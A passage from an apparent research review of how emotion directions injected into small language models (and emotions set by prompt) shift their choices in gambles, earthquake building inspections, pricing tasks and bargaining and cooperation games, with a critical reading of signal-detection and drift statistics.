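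The rise in λ is closer to what Schulreich and colleagues found in frightened people, but pessimism about the odds could also explain it. Suppose fear makes the model treat a fair coin as if it had a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. The model would then accept a gamble only when 0.4G is greater than 0.6L, or when G is greater than 1.5L. This is the same rule as for λ = 1.5, even though the model gives losses no extra weight. Since fear also lowered the weight of moderate chances in the gambles, pessimism could explain both results.

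### Unknown odds

To test ambiguity aversion, Tak and colleagues had models choose between two urns, with the same prize for drawing a red ball from either. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mixture. The unsteered Qwen3-4B strongly preferred the urn with the known mixture. Most of the models tested chose it almost every time, far more consistently than people usually do.

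Injected sadness made Qwen3-4B more willing to choose the unknown urn. The effect was largest for large prizes and grew with steering strength. This matches what Baillon and colleagues found in sad people, and pessimism alone can't explain it.

The high baseline weakens this evidence because random reversals of the model's answers would also look like reduced ambiguity aversion. The larger effect at larger prizes counts somewhat against this explanation, since there is no obvious reason for random reversals to depend on the prize. Steering with a random direction of the same length would test this more directly, but Tak and colleagues don't report that test for this task or the other risk tasks.

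### Buying and selling prices

Tak and colleagues also asked Qwen3-4B to price ordinary objects, such as mugs and notebooks. People usually demand more to sell an object than they would pay for it, and economists often attribute this to loss aversion. Qwen3-4B did the reverse, selling for $5.17 on average but paying up to $7.89. Because the model doesn't have this bias, an emotion's effect on it is hard to interpret, but the prices are useful for comparing two emotions.

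Human studies link sadness to lower selling prices and higher buying prices, and disgust to lower prices for both. Injected sadness raised the model's buying price to $9.95 and left its selling price almost unchanged at $5.21. Injected disgust lowered the selling price to $4.12, as predicted, but raised the buying price to $10.14. Both emotions raised the buying price by more than a quarter, although disgust was expected to lower it, which looks more like a general effect of steering than the effects of two different emotions.

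A similar problem affects choices between money now and more money later. Longer delays should require more compensation, but Qwen3-4B accepted less for waiting longer. Sadness steering didn't consistently correct this, so the task gives little information about emotion.

### Size and reliability of the effects

To compare tasks, Tak and colleagues convert each effect to Hedges' g:

g = J(M_emotion − M_neutral) / s

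The two M values are the average answers with and without the emotion, s is the pooled standard deviation of the answers, and J is a small correction for sample size. The signs are set so that a positive g matches the human prediction. For example, if the gambling rate fell from 50% to 30% over 320 gambles, g would be about 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.57.

Tak and colleagues chart the estimates with their 95% intervals but don't give the values for risk in the text. The most specific figures there are the fitted exponents and values of λ, which are reported without intervals. Neither the estimates nor the fitted values are directly comparable to a human effect size. In a study of people, s reflects differences between individuals, whereas here it reflects differences between prompts given to one model.

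Tak and colleagues conclude that injected emotion has "smaller and less reliable effects" than instructed emotion, though they consider the pattern of its effects more human-like. They add that these effects don't replicate consistently across tasks or model sizes and depend on how the direction is injected.

Results from the other models support this caution. Qwen3-8B has the same design as Qwen3-4B and about twice as many parameters, but its choices between urns under sadness were erratic. In Olmo-3-7B-Thinking, sadness reduced ambiguity aversion, as it did in Qwen3-4B. Fear also changed Olmo's response to losses, but the balance between λ and the entry fee differed from Qwen3-4B's. Olmo's fitted exponents differed less clearly between fear and neutral under injection than under instruction. The shape of the probability weights under fear also varied between models.

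Some models that answered without reasoning also shifted in the predicted direction under emotion steering. This is weak evidence that their attitude to risk changed, because they barely responded to the payoffs in the first place.

### A fear direction in a building inspector

The money gambles do not show whether fear makes a model more careful or only more likely to see danger. Zhou tested a fear direction on grading buildings after earthquakes, a task with known answers, and compared it with random and happy directions.

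The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reads both images and text. Zhou computed the fear direction from FindingEmo, a set of photographs of whole scenes that online participants had labelled by emotion. The direction is the model's average activity on 211 photographs labelled with apprehension, fear or terror, minus its average on 211 neutral ones. Zhou measured this activity at the last token of the prompt, in layers 22 to 24.

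Photographs of ruins can be frightening, so without screening, this direction might represent rubble instead of fear. Zhou removed images whose tags or search terms mentioned subjects such as earthquakes, construction sites or war, then used a separate image model to remove any remaining images that looked like disaster scenes. The screening excluded 45% of the fearful photographs and 7% of the happy ones.

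Zhou then steered the model by adding half the average difference between its activity on fearful and neutral photographs. The added vector was only about 7% as long as the model's existing activity at each layer. As a check, the model labelled the emotions in 280 new photographs. Steering raised the share it called fearful by 45.7 percentage points, compared with 8.6 points for a random direction of the same length. But on the 280 photographs Zhou used to choose the strength, the same fear steering raised the share by only 7.5 points, from 5.4% to 12.9%. Zhou doesn't explain the gap, so it's unclear how strongly the direction affects the model's emotion judgements.

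The building test used 65 cases, of which experts had graded 37 as unsafe, 11 as restricted and 17 as safe to enter. The model first wrote a structured damage report from photographs. It then read this report along with three similar past cases and some inspection rules, and Zhou took the verdict to which it gave the highest probability. The prompts were the same in every condition, and eight unsteered runs gave identical verdicts.

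| Steering | Unsafe buildings found, out of 37 | False alarms, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 (27.0%) | 0 |
| Fear added | 28 (75.7%) | 10 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 |
| Random direction added | 12 (32.4%) | 2 |

Fear steering raised detection by 48.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 30.6 to 66.7. It changed 40 of the 65 verdicts, and 38 of those became more severe. A happiness direction at the same strength raised detection by 2.7 points (p = 0.84), and the random direction raised it by 5.4 points (p = 0.46). Neither increase was statistically significant.

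### Discrimination and the decision criterion

A model could find all 37 unsafe buildings by calling every building unsafe, so finding more of them doesn't mean that it is better at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, measures that ability separately from the tendency to call buildings unsafe.

In the theory, an observer gives each building a score for how dangerous it looks. Unsafe buildings score higher on average than safe ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. The observer calls a building unsafe when its score exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

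Neither quantity is directly visible, but researchers can estimate both from the hit rate H, the share of unsafe buildings that the observer finds, and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. An inspector with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has d′ = 2 and c = 0. A second inspector with 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms also has d′ = 2, but c = 1. The two distinguish unsafe buildings from safe ones equally well, but the second needs more evidence before calling a building unsafe.

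The unsteered model had no false alarms, and z(0) is infinite. Zhou therefore adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, which gives H = 10.5/38 and F = 0.5/29. From these rates,

d′ = −0.594 + 2.115 = 1.521

c = −½(−0.594 − 2.115) = 1.354

With fear added, the corrected rates are 28.5/38 and 10.5/29, so d′ is 1.03 and c is −0.16. The criterion fell by 1.515, from a strong bias against declaring buildings unsafe to nearly neutral, while d′ fell by 0.493. Fear made the model much readier to declare a building unsafe but no better at recognizing which buildings were. In signal detection theory this is a more liberal criterion, although in everyday terms the inspector has become more cautious.

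The criterion result is more reliable than the fall in discrimination. If the unsteered model had raised a single false alarm, its d′ would have been about 1.03, the same as with fear, but fear would still have shifted the criterion by about −1.27. Zhou gives no confidence intervals for either measure. The data support the conclusion that discrimination didn't improve, but they are too limited to show that fear made it worse.

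The same caution applies to the d′ change of −1.628 reported when Zhou subtracts the fear direction. The model never said "unsafe" in that condition, so its verdicts can't show how well it could tell unsafe buildings from the rest. The absence of "unsafe" verdicts does show that the effect reverses, though the unsteered model already gave almost none.

### What the controls leave open

The random direction also made the model slightly more likely to answer "unsafe", moving the criterion by −0.450. The baseline was so near zero that almost any disturbance could produce some extra unsafe verdicts. But the fear direction produced 28 extra and the random direction only 4, so disruption alone probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

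However, Zhou tried only one random direction at this strength. At twice the strength, five other random directions raised detection by 3.8 percentage points on average and 10.8 at most, compared with 62.2 for fear. The gap is large, but with only five random directions for comparison, the p-value can't be lower than 1/6, about 0.17.

The happiness result shows that emotional content in general is not enough to produce the effect. It doesn't show that the effect is specific to fear, because Zhou had no working direction for another unpleasant emotion. The sadness direction made the model label nearly all photographs as sad at every strength tested, and Zhou didn't test anger. The fear direction could therefore represent unpleasantness, or it could represent danger, since the fearful photographs show threatening situations even after the screening. Making everything look more dangerous would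 affect a hazard inspection even if nothing in the model resembled a frightened mood.

Zhou also looked for individual units in the model that respond to fear. Switching off the 256 best candidates reduced the model's recognition of fearful photographs by 12.9 percentage points and barely affected its recognition of other emotions. Neither switching them off nor doubling their activity changed detection of unsafe buildings by more than 2.7 points. Steering apparently does not change the model's verdicts through the units it needs to recognize fear.

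### Where the shift happens

Steering only while the model wrote its damage report produced 94.4% of the full effect on detection. Steering only while it judged a fixed report produced 5.6%, which was one additional unsafe building found. Fear steering mainly changed how the model described the photographs and hardly changed how it judged a given description.

A change in "criterion" here doesn't necessarily mean that the threshold moved. If fear added the same amount to every building's danger score and left the threshold alone, hits and false alarms would rise exactly as if the threshold had moved down, so the formulas can't distinguish the two cases. The stage results favour a change in what the model reports seeing over a reduced willingness to take a chance on the same damage.

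Exaggerated damage alone doesn't explain the change in verdicts. Adding fear raised the average total severity in the reports from 5.02 to 6.57, but subtracting fear also raised it, from 5.31 to 6.60, while the verdicts moved the other way. Across the buildings with usable reports in both conditions, changes in severity correlated only weakly with changes in the verdict (0.31). Something else in the wording of the reports must have influenced the second stage.

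Zhou argues that the unsteered model could already recognise the damage and was only biased against calling buildings unsafe. The evidence for this is mixed. When Zhou replaced only the model's descriptions of the damage with correct ones, the model identified 23 of the 37 unsafe buildings, more than twice as many as before, with no false alarms. The bias remained, however (c = 0.907).

Fear steering did better than simply lowering the probability at which the model declares a building unsafe. When Zhou set that threshold to give 38 unsafe verdicts, the same number as with fear steering, d′ was 0.529, compared with 1.03 for steering. These scores correspond to 25 hits and 13 false alarms with the lower threshold, and 28 hits and 10 false alarms with steering. A difference of only three hits and three false alarms could easily change with another sample.

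### A hazard verdict is not a gamble

Zhou's experiment covers one model and 65 buildings. Most of the buildings are unsafe, so any intervention that produces more unsafe verdicts looks better than it would on a balanced sample. The model's overall classification score rose under fear, but only one of the 24 comparisons of that score remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The large change in detection is more convincing, though it still needs to be replicated on other buildings and models.

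Even a successful repetition would be weak evidence about willingness to take risks with money. The building prompts offer no sure amount to give up and no stake to lose. They also mention no downside to closing a safe building, so a model can raise more alarms without giving anything up. A fear-steered model that refuses a good lottery accepts a lower average payoff, whereas one that condemns more buildings may just be describing them as more dangerous.

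In both studies, fear pushed models toward the cautious answer, and it may have done so by making their estimates of the odds more pessimistic. But the studies used different models and different directions, so they don't show that the same internal change produces both kinds of caution. Applying Zhou's fear direction to Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the money gambles would test that directly, especially if the researchers also asked the model to estimate the chance of winning.

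## Results for ultimatum, trust and cooperation games

Steering small models with emotion directions changes many of their answers in bargaining and cooperation games, but only a small part of this change matches the predictions from human studies. Most of the agreement comes from the responder role in the ultimatum game, where all unpleasant emotions are predicted to increase rejection. There is almost no agreement in the games where fear and anger are predicted to have opposite effects.

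### Average results for 23 models

Lin and colleagues steered 23 open models with roughly 270 million to 4 billion parameters. Seventeen read only text, and six also read images. The trust and ultimatum games have two roles each, so the seven games give nine results per model. The table averages the published values over all 23 models. It covers answers given without written reasoning, the study's main setting. The second column shows how many of the six emotions have a human prediction other than "neutral or weak".

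| Game and role | Emotions with a prediction | Drift magnitude | Aligned drift | Models with positive aligned drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, responder | 5 | 0.27 | 0.137 | 23 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0.22 | 0.030 | 21 |
| Trust game, trustee | None listed | 0.22 | 0.028 | 17 |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 0.15 | 0.027 | 17 |
| Trust game, investor | 4 | 0.21 | 0.018 | 18 |
| Escalation game | 2 | 0.21 | 0.003 | 15 |
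| Beauty contest | 1 | 0.22 | 0.003 | 15 |
| Sealed-bid auction | 6 | 0.23 | 0.002 | 14 |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | None listed | 0.29 | 0.002 | 14 |

Across all nine roles, the average drift magnitude is 0.22 and the average aligned drift is 0.028. In a game with yes-or-no answers, about 22 of every 100 answers would change, with a net gain of about 3 in the predicted direction. Without the ultimatum responder, the average aligned drift falls by half, to 0.014.

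The values for the trustee and the proposer are hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues' prediction table covers sending money in the trust game and rejecting offers in the ultimatum game, but not returning money or making offers. They must have assigned an expected direction to each of those two roles, but they don't state it.

The number of predictions also limits each score, because movement under an emotion with a neutral prediction counts as zero. If all six emotions move answers equally, at most two-sixths of the movement can count in the stag hunt and five-sixths for the ultimatum responder. Dividing by these fractions raises the aligned drift to about 0.08 for the stag hunt and 0.16 for the responder. The responder still comes first, but its score is now twice the stag hunt's instead of five times.

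### Why the ultimatum responder scores so well

The responder accounts for 55% of all the aligned drift in the table. The next table shows its contribution in some individual models, again without written reasoning. The last column gives the responder's share of the sum of each model's nine aligned drifts.

| Model | Drift magnitude, all roles | Aligned drift, all roles | Aligned drift, responder | Responder's share |
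|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.309 | 46% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.149 | 0.074 | 0.343 | 52% |
| Zamba2-2.7B | 0.289 | 0.054 | 0.332 | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.246 | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.158 | 0.018 | 0.080 | 50% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.228 | 0.001 | 0.015 | Total near zero |

When Llama-3.2-1B reasons in writing first, its average aligned drift rises to 0.063. Its nine values add up to 0.572, and the responder accounts for 0.329 of that total, or 58%.

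Phi-4-mini's answers as responder had a drift magnitude of 0.394 and an aligned drift of 0.343, so nearly all of the movement went in the predicted direction. Random reversals of its answers could produce such a one-sided result only if the unsteered model accepted almost every offer, and the drift measures don't include its unsteered rejection rate.

However, the human predictions make this role easy to match. Anger, disgust, fear and sadness should all increase rejection, and surprise should do little. Suppose that all six emotion directions had exactly the same effect on a model and raised its rejection rate from 20% to 60%. The four unpleasant emotions would each score 0.4 and surprise would score 0. Happiness would score −0.4 if the prediction is that it reduces rejection. The average would be

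(4 × 0.4 + 0 − 0.4) / 6 = 0.2

This is higher than the actual average of 0.137, although the model in the example doesn't distinguish between emotions at all.

Lin and colleagues report a clear difference between positive and negative emotions. Happiness and surprise were associated with more trust, sharing and cooperation, and anger and disgust with more avoidance or punishment. This suggests that not all steering directions have the same effect, but it doesn't show that the models distinguish between unpleasant emotions.

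The scenarios also complicate the prediction that fear increases rejection. Just over half of the ultimatum scenarios (1,211 of 2,314) come from Diplomacy, where rejecting means defying a threat rather than refusing a small share of money. A frightened player might well give in to a threat, so a fear-steered model that rejects more in these scenarios would match the prediction table but look more defiant than afraid.

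### Trust

Investors' answers in the trust game moved about as much as answers in most other roles, but mostly not in the predicted direction. Llama-3.2-3B was the main exception, with an aligned drift of 0.123 as investor and 0.149 as trustee. Phi-4-mini had an aligned drift of 0.144 as trustee but only 0.043 as investor. As investor, Qwen3-1.7B moved slightly against the predictions (−0.019), and Qwen3-4B was close to zero.

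An investor who sends more, whether a person or a model, may be more generous or may just expect a larger return. *Persona Vectors in Games* suggests that models represent generosity and expectations separately. It built one direction in Qwen 2.5-7B for the model's own altruism and another for the altruism it expects from other players. The second direction had more effect on the model's predictions of what a partner would give. Lin and colleagues measure only the model's choice, so their trust results could reflect a change in either generosity or expectations. Asking the steered investor how much it expects to get back would help separate the two.

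### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Aligned drift in the prisoner's dilemma was positive in 21 of the 23 models, though usually small. Zamba2-1.2B had the highest value (0.089), followed by Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.080). Gemma-3-4B changed many more answers than most models, with a drift magnitude of 0.386, but its aligned drift was only 0.009.

The results fit the prediction table better than they fit the most direct human evidence. The table predicts that happiness increases cooperation, but Kjell and Thompson found no significant effect of induced emotion in their repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model with a positive score may be reproducing a common belief about emotion and cooperation that experiments on people haven't established.

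The stag hunt provides the best evidence in the study that a model responds to particular emotions. Only happiness and fear have predictions in this game: happiness should increase stag hunting and fear should reduce it. Phi-4-mini changed few answers, with a drift magnitude of 0.085, but its aligned drift was 0.064. If both numbers are averages over all six emotions, as the published formulas imply, happiness and fear together produced at least three-quarters of the total movement:

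0.064 / 0.085 ≈ 0.75

In Phi-4-mini, happiness and fear changed the answers much more than anger, disgust, sadness and surprise did together. If all six emotions had the same effect, happiness and fear would produce only a third of the change. A general response to unpleasantness would not produce this pattern, because anger, disgust and sadness are unpleasant too.

Five other models exceed one-third by this calculation, including Llama-3.2-3B (59%) and Qwen2.5-3B (40%). Some of them changed so few answers that the ratio means little. Qwen3-4B, for example, reached 47%, but its drift magnitude was only 0.015. The human side of the comparison is also weak, because the prediction of how fear affects people in the stag hunt comes mainly from theory and similar tasks.

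### Games in which fear and anger should differ

The escalation game and the sealed-bid auction are especially useful for comparing emotions because anger should make players persist longer and bid more, while fear should do the opposite. Answers moved about as much in these two games as elsewhere, but the average aligned drift was only 0.003 in the escalation game and 0.002 in the auction.

A model that responded only to how unpleasant an emotion is would produce this result. If fear and anger both reduced persistence by 20 percentage points in the escalation game, fear would score 0.2 and anger −0.2, and the scores would cancel out. For the auction, the predictions in the table are higher bids under anger and sadness and lower bids under fear and disgust, so an equal change in bids under all four would also cancel out.

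On average, these models show no sign of the contrast between fear and anger that the appraisal-tendency account predicts. The predictions for these two games may be wrong about people, since they rely heavily on evidence from other tasks. The directions may also represent fear or anger poorly, as the weak self-report results for fear suggest.

Lin and colleagues describe some of the escalation results as reversals of human expectations, citing Qwen2.5-0.5B and InternVL3-1B, but "no consistent direction" would be a better description. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a drift magnitude of 0.416 and an aligned drift of −0.005. If all six emotions had moved its answers equally, a complete reversal for fear and anger would have given an aligned drift of about −0.14. With written reasoning, its aligned drift was −0.014, still close to zero. The clearest reversals are in the auction,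 where Llama-3.2-1B scored −0.050, Qwen2.5-0.5B −0.031 and Zamba2-1.2B −0.030.

### Differences between models

The Gemma-3 models changed many answers, but the changes did not follow the human predictions. Without written reasoning, the versions with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters had drift magnitudes of 0.300, 0.199 and 0.228, similar to those of other models. Their aligned drifts were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.001.

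Steering strength barely affected Gemma either. The smallest version's drift magnitude was 0.304 at strengths of both 0.6 and 1.5, and the largest version's went from 0.227 to 0.228. If the emotion direction caused these changes, multiplying it by 2.5 should have had a visible effect. Gemma's answers may be so close to ties that any disturbance changes them, or the steered and unsteered runs may have differed in some other way.

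Several other models responded more as expected. As steering strength increased from 0.6 to 1.5, aligned drift rose steadily from 0.050 to 0.090 in Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.052 to 0.086 in Phi-4-mini, and from 0.024 to 0.055 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A gradual increase is better evidence of an emotional effect than a single positive average.

The results for Llama-3.2-1B are inconsistent. Its average aligned drift without written reasoning is 0.039 in the main results, but the breakdown by strength shows drift falling from 0.007 at strength 0.6 to −0.009 at 0.8 and −0.020 at 1.0. Drift at 1.5 would have to be about 0.18 to produce the reported average. The model is therefore a poor leading example of human-like behaviour, despite its relatively high average.

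Models that also read images matched the predictions less well. Their average aligned drift was 0.010, compared with 0.034 for the text-only models. The difference also appears within the Phi-4 family, where aligned drift was 0.074 for Phi-4-mini and 0.001 for Phi-4-multimodal. Lin and colleagues created a picture for each emotional description with the image generator DALL-E 3, so the gap could reflect the emotional material as well as the models.

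Randomness in the answers doesn't explain most of the changes, since 256 of the 378 conditions were significant in the repeat with sampled answers from Qwen2.5, and only 71 changed sign. But this test counts any change in behaviour, whether or not people would be expected to show it. It confirms that steering reliably affects these models' choices but doesn't measure how human-like the effects are. Lin and colleagues say they chose Qwen2.5 because it had the highest aligned drift, although Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini both score higher in their main results.

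### Unfair offers under sadness and disgust

Tak and colleagues tested a more conventional ultimatum game with exact amounts of money. Each prompt gave a split, and the model had to answer with the single word "ACCEPT" or "REJECT". Qwen3-4B rejected more unfair offers when steered toward sadness or disgust, as people do when they feel these emotions. Most of the other models changed in the same direction, but the non-reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B showed a weaker or opposite effect.

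They don't distinguish between injected and instructed emotion when describing this result, so their description is evidence that emotion steering in general increased rejection, but not clear evidence that injection alone did. Lin and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B provide some support for an effect of injection, since the model's aligned drift as ultimatum responder was positive both without written reasoning (0.080) and with it (0.050).

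The overall rejection rate also combines 47 very different offers, ranging from 1 dollar out of 15 to 7 out of 15. Of these, 27 are below the 30% level at which people often reject even without an induced emotion. A model that punishes unfairness should reject 1 out of 15 much more often than 7 out of 15, while one that has become generally inclined to answer "REJECT" would turn down both. Tak and colleagues record the responder's share for each offer, so plotting rejection against that share would distinguish the two.

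Researchers can also ask a model for the lowest offer it would accept, as *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) did with unsteered models. A higher minimum indicates a greater willingness to punish unfairness. Because the answer is an amount of money, a bias towards the word "REJECT" could not produce a higher minimum, and a small change in attitude would be easier to detect than from accept-or-reject decisions.

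### Dictator gifts under sadness

In the dictator game, Tak and colleagues gave the model between 5 and 15 dollars and listed every whole-dollar amount it could give away. In this game, they report that both injected and instructed sadness increased giving in the models that reason before answering. The results were weaker and less consistent in models that answered without reasoning.

This matches the human study by Tan and Forgas, who found that sad people made fairer splits. Tak and colleagues also cite an experiment by Pérez-Dueñas and colleagues (2018), in which people gave more after seeing unpleasant pictures. Unpleasant emotion in general may therefore increase giving, which weakens the case for an effect specific to sadness.

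Another, simpler explanation for the increase in both rejection and giving could be that the steering direction makes the model put less weight on money. Both leave it with less money, so this would increase both without making the model sad or fair. This is plausible because the unsteered Qwen3-4B tends to maximize its payoff. A player that always did so would accept every positive offer and give nothing away, so a steered model could depart from that behaviour only by rejecting or giving more. Researchers could test this explanation by offering the sadness-steered model a choice between 5 dollars and 3 dollars for itself, with no other player involved. If it sometimes chose the 3 dollars, concern for fairness could not explain the choice.

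The ultimatum and dictator tasks are also limited because neither includes an emotion that should have the opposite effect to those tested. Tak and colleagues test sadness and disgust in the ultimatum game, where both increase rejection in people, and only sadness in the dictator game. Adding happiness would make the test stronger, because most studies find that it reduces rejection, and Tan and Forgas found that it makes dictators more selfish.

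### Welfare decisions under anger and sadness

Anger and sadness do have opposing predictions in the welfare task. In experiments by Small and Lerner (2008), angry people allocated less help to welfare recipients than people in a neutral state, while sad people allocated more. The difference disappeared when participants had to keep something else in mind, which suggests the effect depends on how carefully people think about each case.

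Tak and colleagues described people in financial difficulty to a model and asked it whether public assistance should increase or decrease. In one case, a patient recovering from pneumonia needs $225 for home oxygen. The model chose one of five answers, from "Significantly Increased" to "Significantly Decreased".

| Emotion | People | Qwen3-4B, injected | Qwen3-4B, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | More assistance | Significantly more | No consistent change |
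| Anger | Less assistance | Significantly more | No consistent change |

With anger included, the results look more like a general effect of unpleasantness, or of steering itself, than a human-like response to each emotion. The sadness result alone would have looked human-like. An effect of unpleasantness is plausible because Tak and colleagues built both the sadness and anger directions by comparison with neutral text. Anger also frequently increased assistance in models other than Qwen3-4B, and under both methods, not only injection.

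Tak and colleagues suggest that their anger direction may combine ordinary anger with moral outrage, or with an emotion related to compassion. Someone irritated by a welfare applicant would probably offer less help, while someone outraged that a sick person can't afford oxygen would offer more.

Results from the legal task are consistent with this interpretation. The task asks how much blame and punishment a wrongdoer deserves, such as a salesman who knowingly sells a car with a hidden defect. Anger made Qwen3-4B recommend harsher punishment, as it does in people. In models that reason first, injected anger tended to increase both blame and recommended punishment. Turning reasoning off weakened, removed or reversed the effect in some models. More help for the patient and more punishment for the salesman could both come from outrage on behalf of victims, or from a general tendency to choose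 "more" whenever a question asks how much.

Researchers could test these explanations by describing applicants who had caused their own difficulties. Ordinary anger and outrage should both reduce assistance to these applicants, but a general preference for "more" should still increase it. Researchers could also repeat the original task with an anger direction built by comparing anger with other unpleasant emotions, which would remove much of what anger shares with sadness.

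### Punishing free-riders in public-goods games

The model loses nothing by making a harsh recommendation, so the legal task doesn't show whether anger would make it pay to punish someone. Public-goods experiments can test this by adding a second stage, in which each player sees what everyone put into the common pot and can then pay to reduce another player's earnings. In a one-off game, a player who pays to punish a free-rider gets nothing back.

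No published experiment appears to have injected an emotion into a model and then measured this kind of punishment. *Outraged AI* (2025) studies models that can pay to punish unfairness towards someone else, but it relies on the models' self-reported emotions instead of steering. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* steers public-goods contributions, but it uses a direction for altruism rather than an emotion.

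The closest steering result comes from *Persona Vectors in Games*, which tested a forgiveness direction in several games, including one with costly punishment. With stronger steering, another model rated Qwen 2.5-7B's answers as more forgiving, but Qwen's choices in the punishment game became less forgiving. An anger direction could fail similarly, producing angry explanations without making the model pay more to punish, so researchers need to measure spending directly.

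*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) provides a baseline from unsteered models, which behaved very differently from humans. Adding the punishment stage raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens in the human study used for comparison, but in the models contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. The 32-billion-parameter model directed its punishment at low contributors, but this targeting showed no clear trend with size. Models of every size showed almost no retaliation, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12 between the punishment a model received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

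A rise in other players' contributions would be a poor sign that steering had increased punishment, because unsteered models don't contribute more when they face punishment. Scripted players with fixed contributions would be better for measuring punishment, because the steered and unsteered models would then see exactly the same behaviour.

Total spending on punishment isn't enough either. Suppose the model contributes 20 tokens and the three other players contribute 20, 20 and 2. One steered model spends 6 tokens punishing the free-rider. Another spends 2 tokens on each player. Both spend 6 in total, but only the first is punishing low contributions. Researchers could separate the two by fitting

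punishment = a + b × shortfall

where the shortfall is how much less the other player contributed than the model did. The first model has a = 0 and b = 6/18 ≈ 0.33, and the second has a = 2 and b = 0. If anger makes a model care more about free-riding, b should rise. General hostility or disrupted reasoning would be more likely to raise a.

The study would also need to vary the price of punishment. A model that is inclined to punish but still responds to payoffs should buy less punishment as the price rises, while one that has stopped responding to payoffs should buy it regardless of price. An anger direction could also raise the probability of the word "punishment" itself, so the wording matters. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* tests the same costly sanction under four labels, including "deduction" and "fee", and a steering study could do the same.

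Steering with fear, sadness and disgust directions would show whether any increase in punishment is specific to anger, and steering with a random direction of the same length would show how much punishment comes from disruption alone. Researchers would also need data from people who played the same game while angry about something unrelated, because Heffner and FeldmanHall studied only emotions that arose during play.

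## Instructed emotion, injected emotion and written reasoning

Telling a model to be afraid tests something different from adding a fear direction to its activations. The instruction names the emotion, so the model can answer from the common view that frightened people avoid risks. Answers that match human studies may therefore reflect only that common view and the model's ability to follow instructions, with no change in how it weighs risks.

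Injection gives the model no such premise. The two methods also fail in different ways, and the reasoning that some models write before answering helps explain why.

### Emotional prompts in bargaining and repeated games

Early work on emotion in these games relied on prompts. In *EAI* (2024), Mozikov, Severin and colleagues wrote one of five emotions into the instructions of 11 language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of LLaMA-2. Some prompts gave no cause for the emotion, some attributed it to the other player (an integral emotion), and some attributed it to an outside event (an incidental emotion). The cause can affect how people play. In one experiment, disgust at an opponent lowered ultimatum offers, but disgust from elsewhere did not. The main table in *EAI* gives only one direction of effect for each emotion, so it doesn't show whether the cause affected the models'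 behavior.

The table below shows how many of the 11 models moved in each direction with English prompts. Where the counts add up to less than 11, the other models didn't change. The columns for people show the directions that Mozikov and colleagues took from human experiments.

| Instructed emotion | Dictator gifts rose / fell | People's gifts | Ultimatum acceptance rose / fell | People's acceptance |
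|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2 / 9 | Rise | 0 / 11 | Falls |
| Disgust | 3 / 6 | Fall | 0 / 11 | Rises |
| Fear | 3 / 6 | Rise | 4 / 7 | Rises |
| Happiness | 6 / 4 | Fall | 7 / 4 | Falls |
| Sadness | 6 / 5 | Rise | 1 / 10 | Falls |

Anger made every model accept fewer offers and made most of them less generous as dictators. In the human experiments listed in the table, however, anger increased dictator gifts. A model that reasoned from the common idea of anger would make this mistake, because most people would expect an angry player to give less as well as accept fewer offers.

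The benchmark may have the direction of some human effects wrong. In the table, disgust raises people's acceptance of ultimatum offers and happiness lowers it, but most experiments that induced these emotions found the reverse. Disgust lowers acceptance in all 11 models, which matches those experiments but not the benchmark.

The language of the prompt also affected the results. GPT-4o's average dictator gift was 13% in English and 42% in Russian. GPT-3.5 matched the direction of emotions' effects on people fairly well in English but poorly in Russian, while GigaChat, a model trained mainly on Russian, did better in Russian. The effect of an emotion conveyed in words depends on what the model has learned about those words.

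Mozikov and colleagues also had models play repeated games against scripted opponents, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies the model's last move. In the prisoner's dilemma, anger and fear led to more defection, especially in the larger models, and happiness led to more cooperation. In the public-goods game, anger and disgust led to more free-riding by the commercial models. These results are closer to the usual expectations about emotion than to Kjell and Thompson's null result in people. The researchers also asked each model about its emotions in every round, which would have kept reminding it of its assigned role.

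### Instructed emotion in gambles and prices

Tak and colleagues gave small open models a similar instruction, mostly with sample comments in the intended tone, and varied the strength with words such as "highly". Even mild fear stopped Qwen3-4B from gambling altogether. Softer wording didn't reliably weaken the effect, whereas the effect of injected fear grew gradually with steering strength. Instructed anger made the model gamble even when the lottery was worth less than the sure amount.

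Instructed fear also made the model refuse every coin toss that could lose money, so its loss aversion can't be estimated. It even refused the toss that wins 14 dollars or loses 5, which gains 4.50 dollars on average.

Sadness is a more useful comparison because most people would not guess the human finding, which is that sad people become more willing to bet on unknown odds. Instructed sadness made Qwen3-4B somewhat less willing, as would be expected if its choices followed from the assumption that sad people are pessimistic. Injected sadness made it more willing, as in people.

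In the pricing task, instructed emotions matched human behavior more closely than injected ones. Instructed disgust lowered both prices, as disgust does in people, cutting Qwen3-4B's average selling price from $5.17 to $3.18 and its buying price from $7.89 to $4.82. In human studies, sadness lowers selling prices and raises buying prices, but instructed sadness lowered both, to $4.45 and $7.44.

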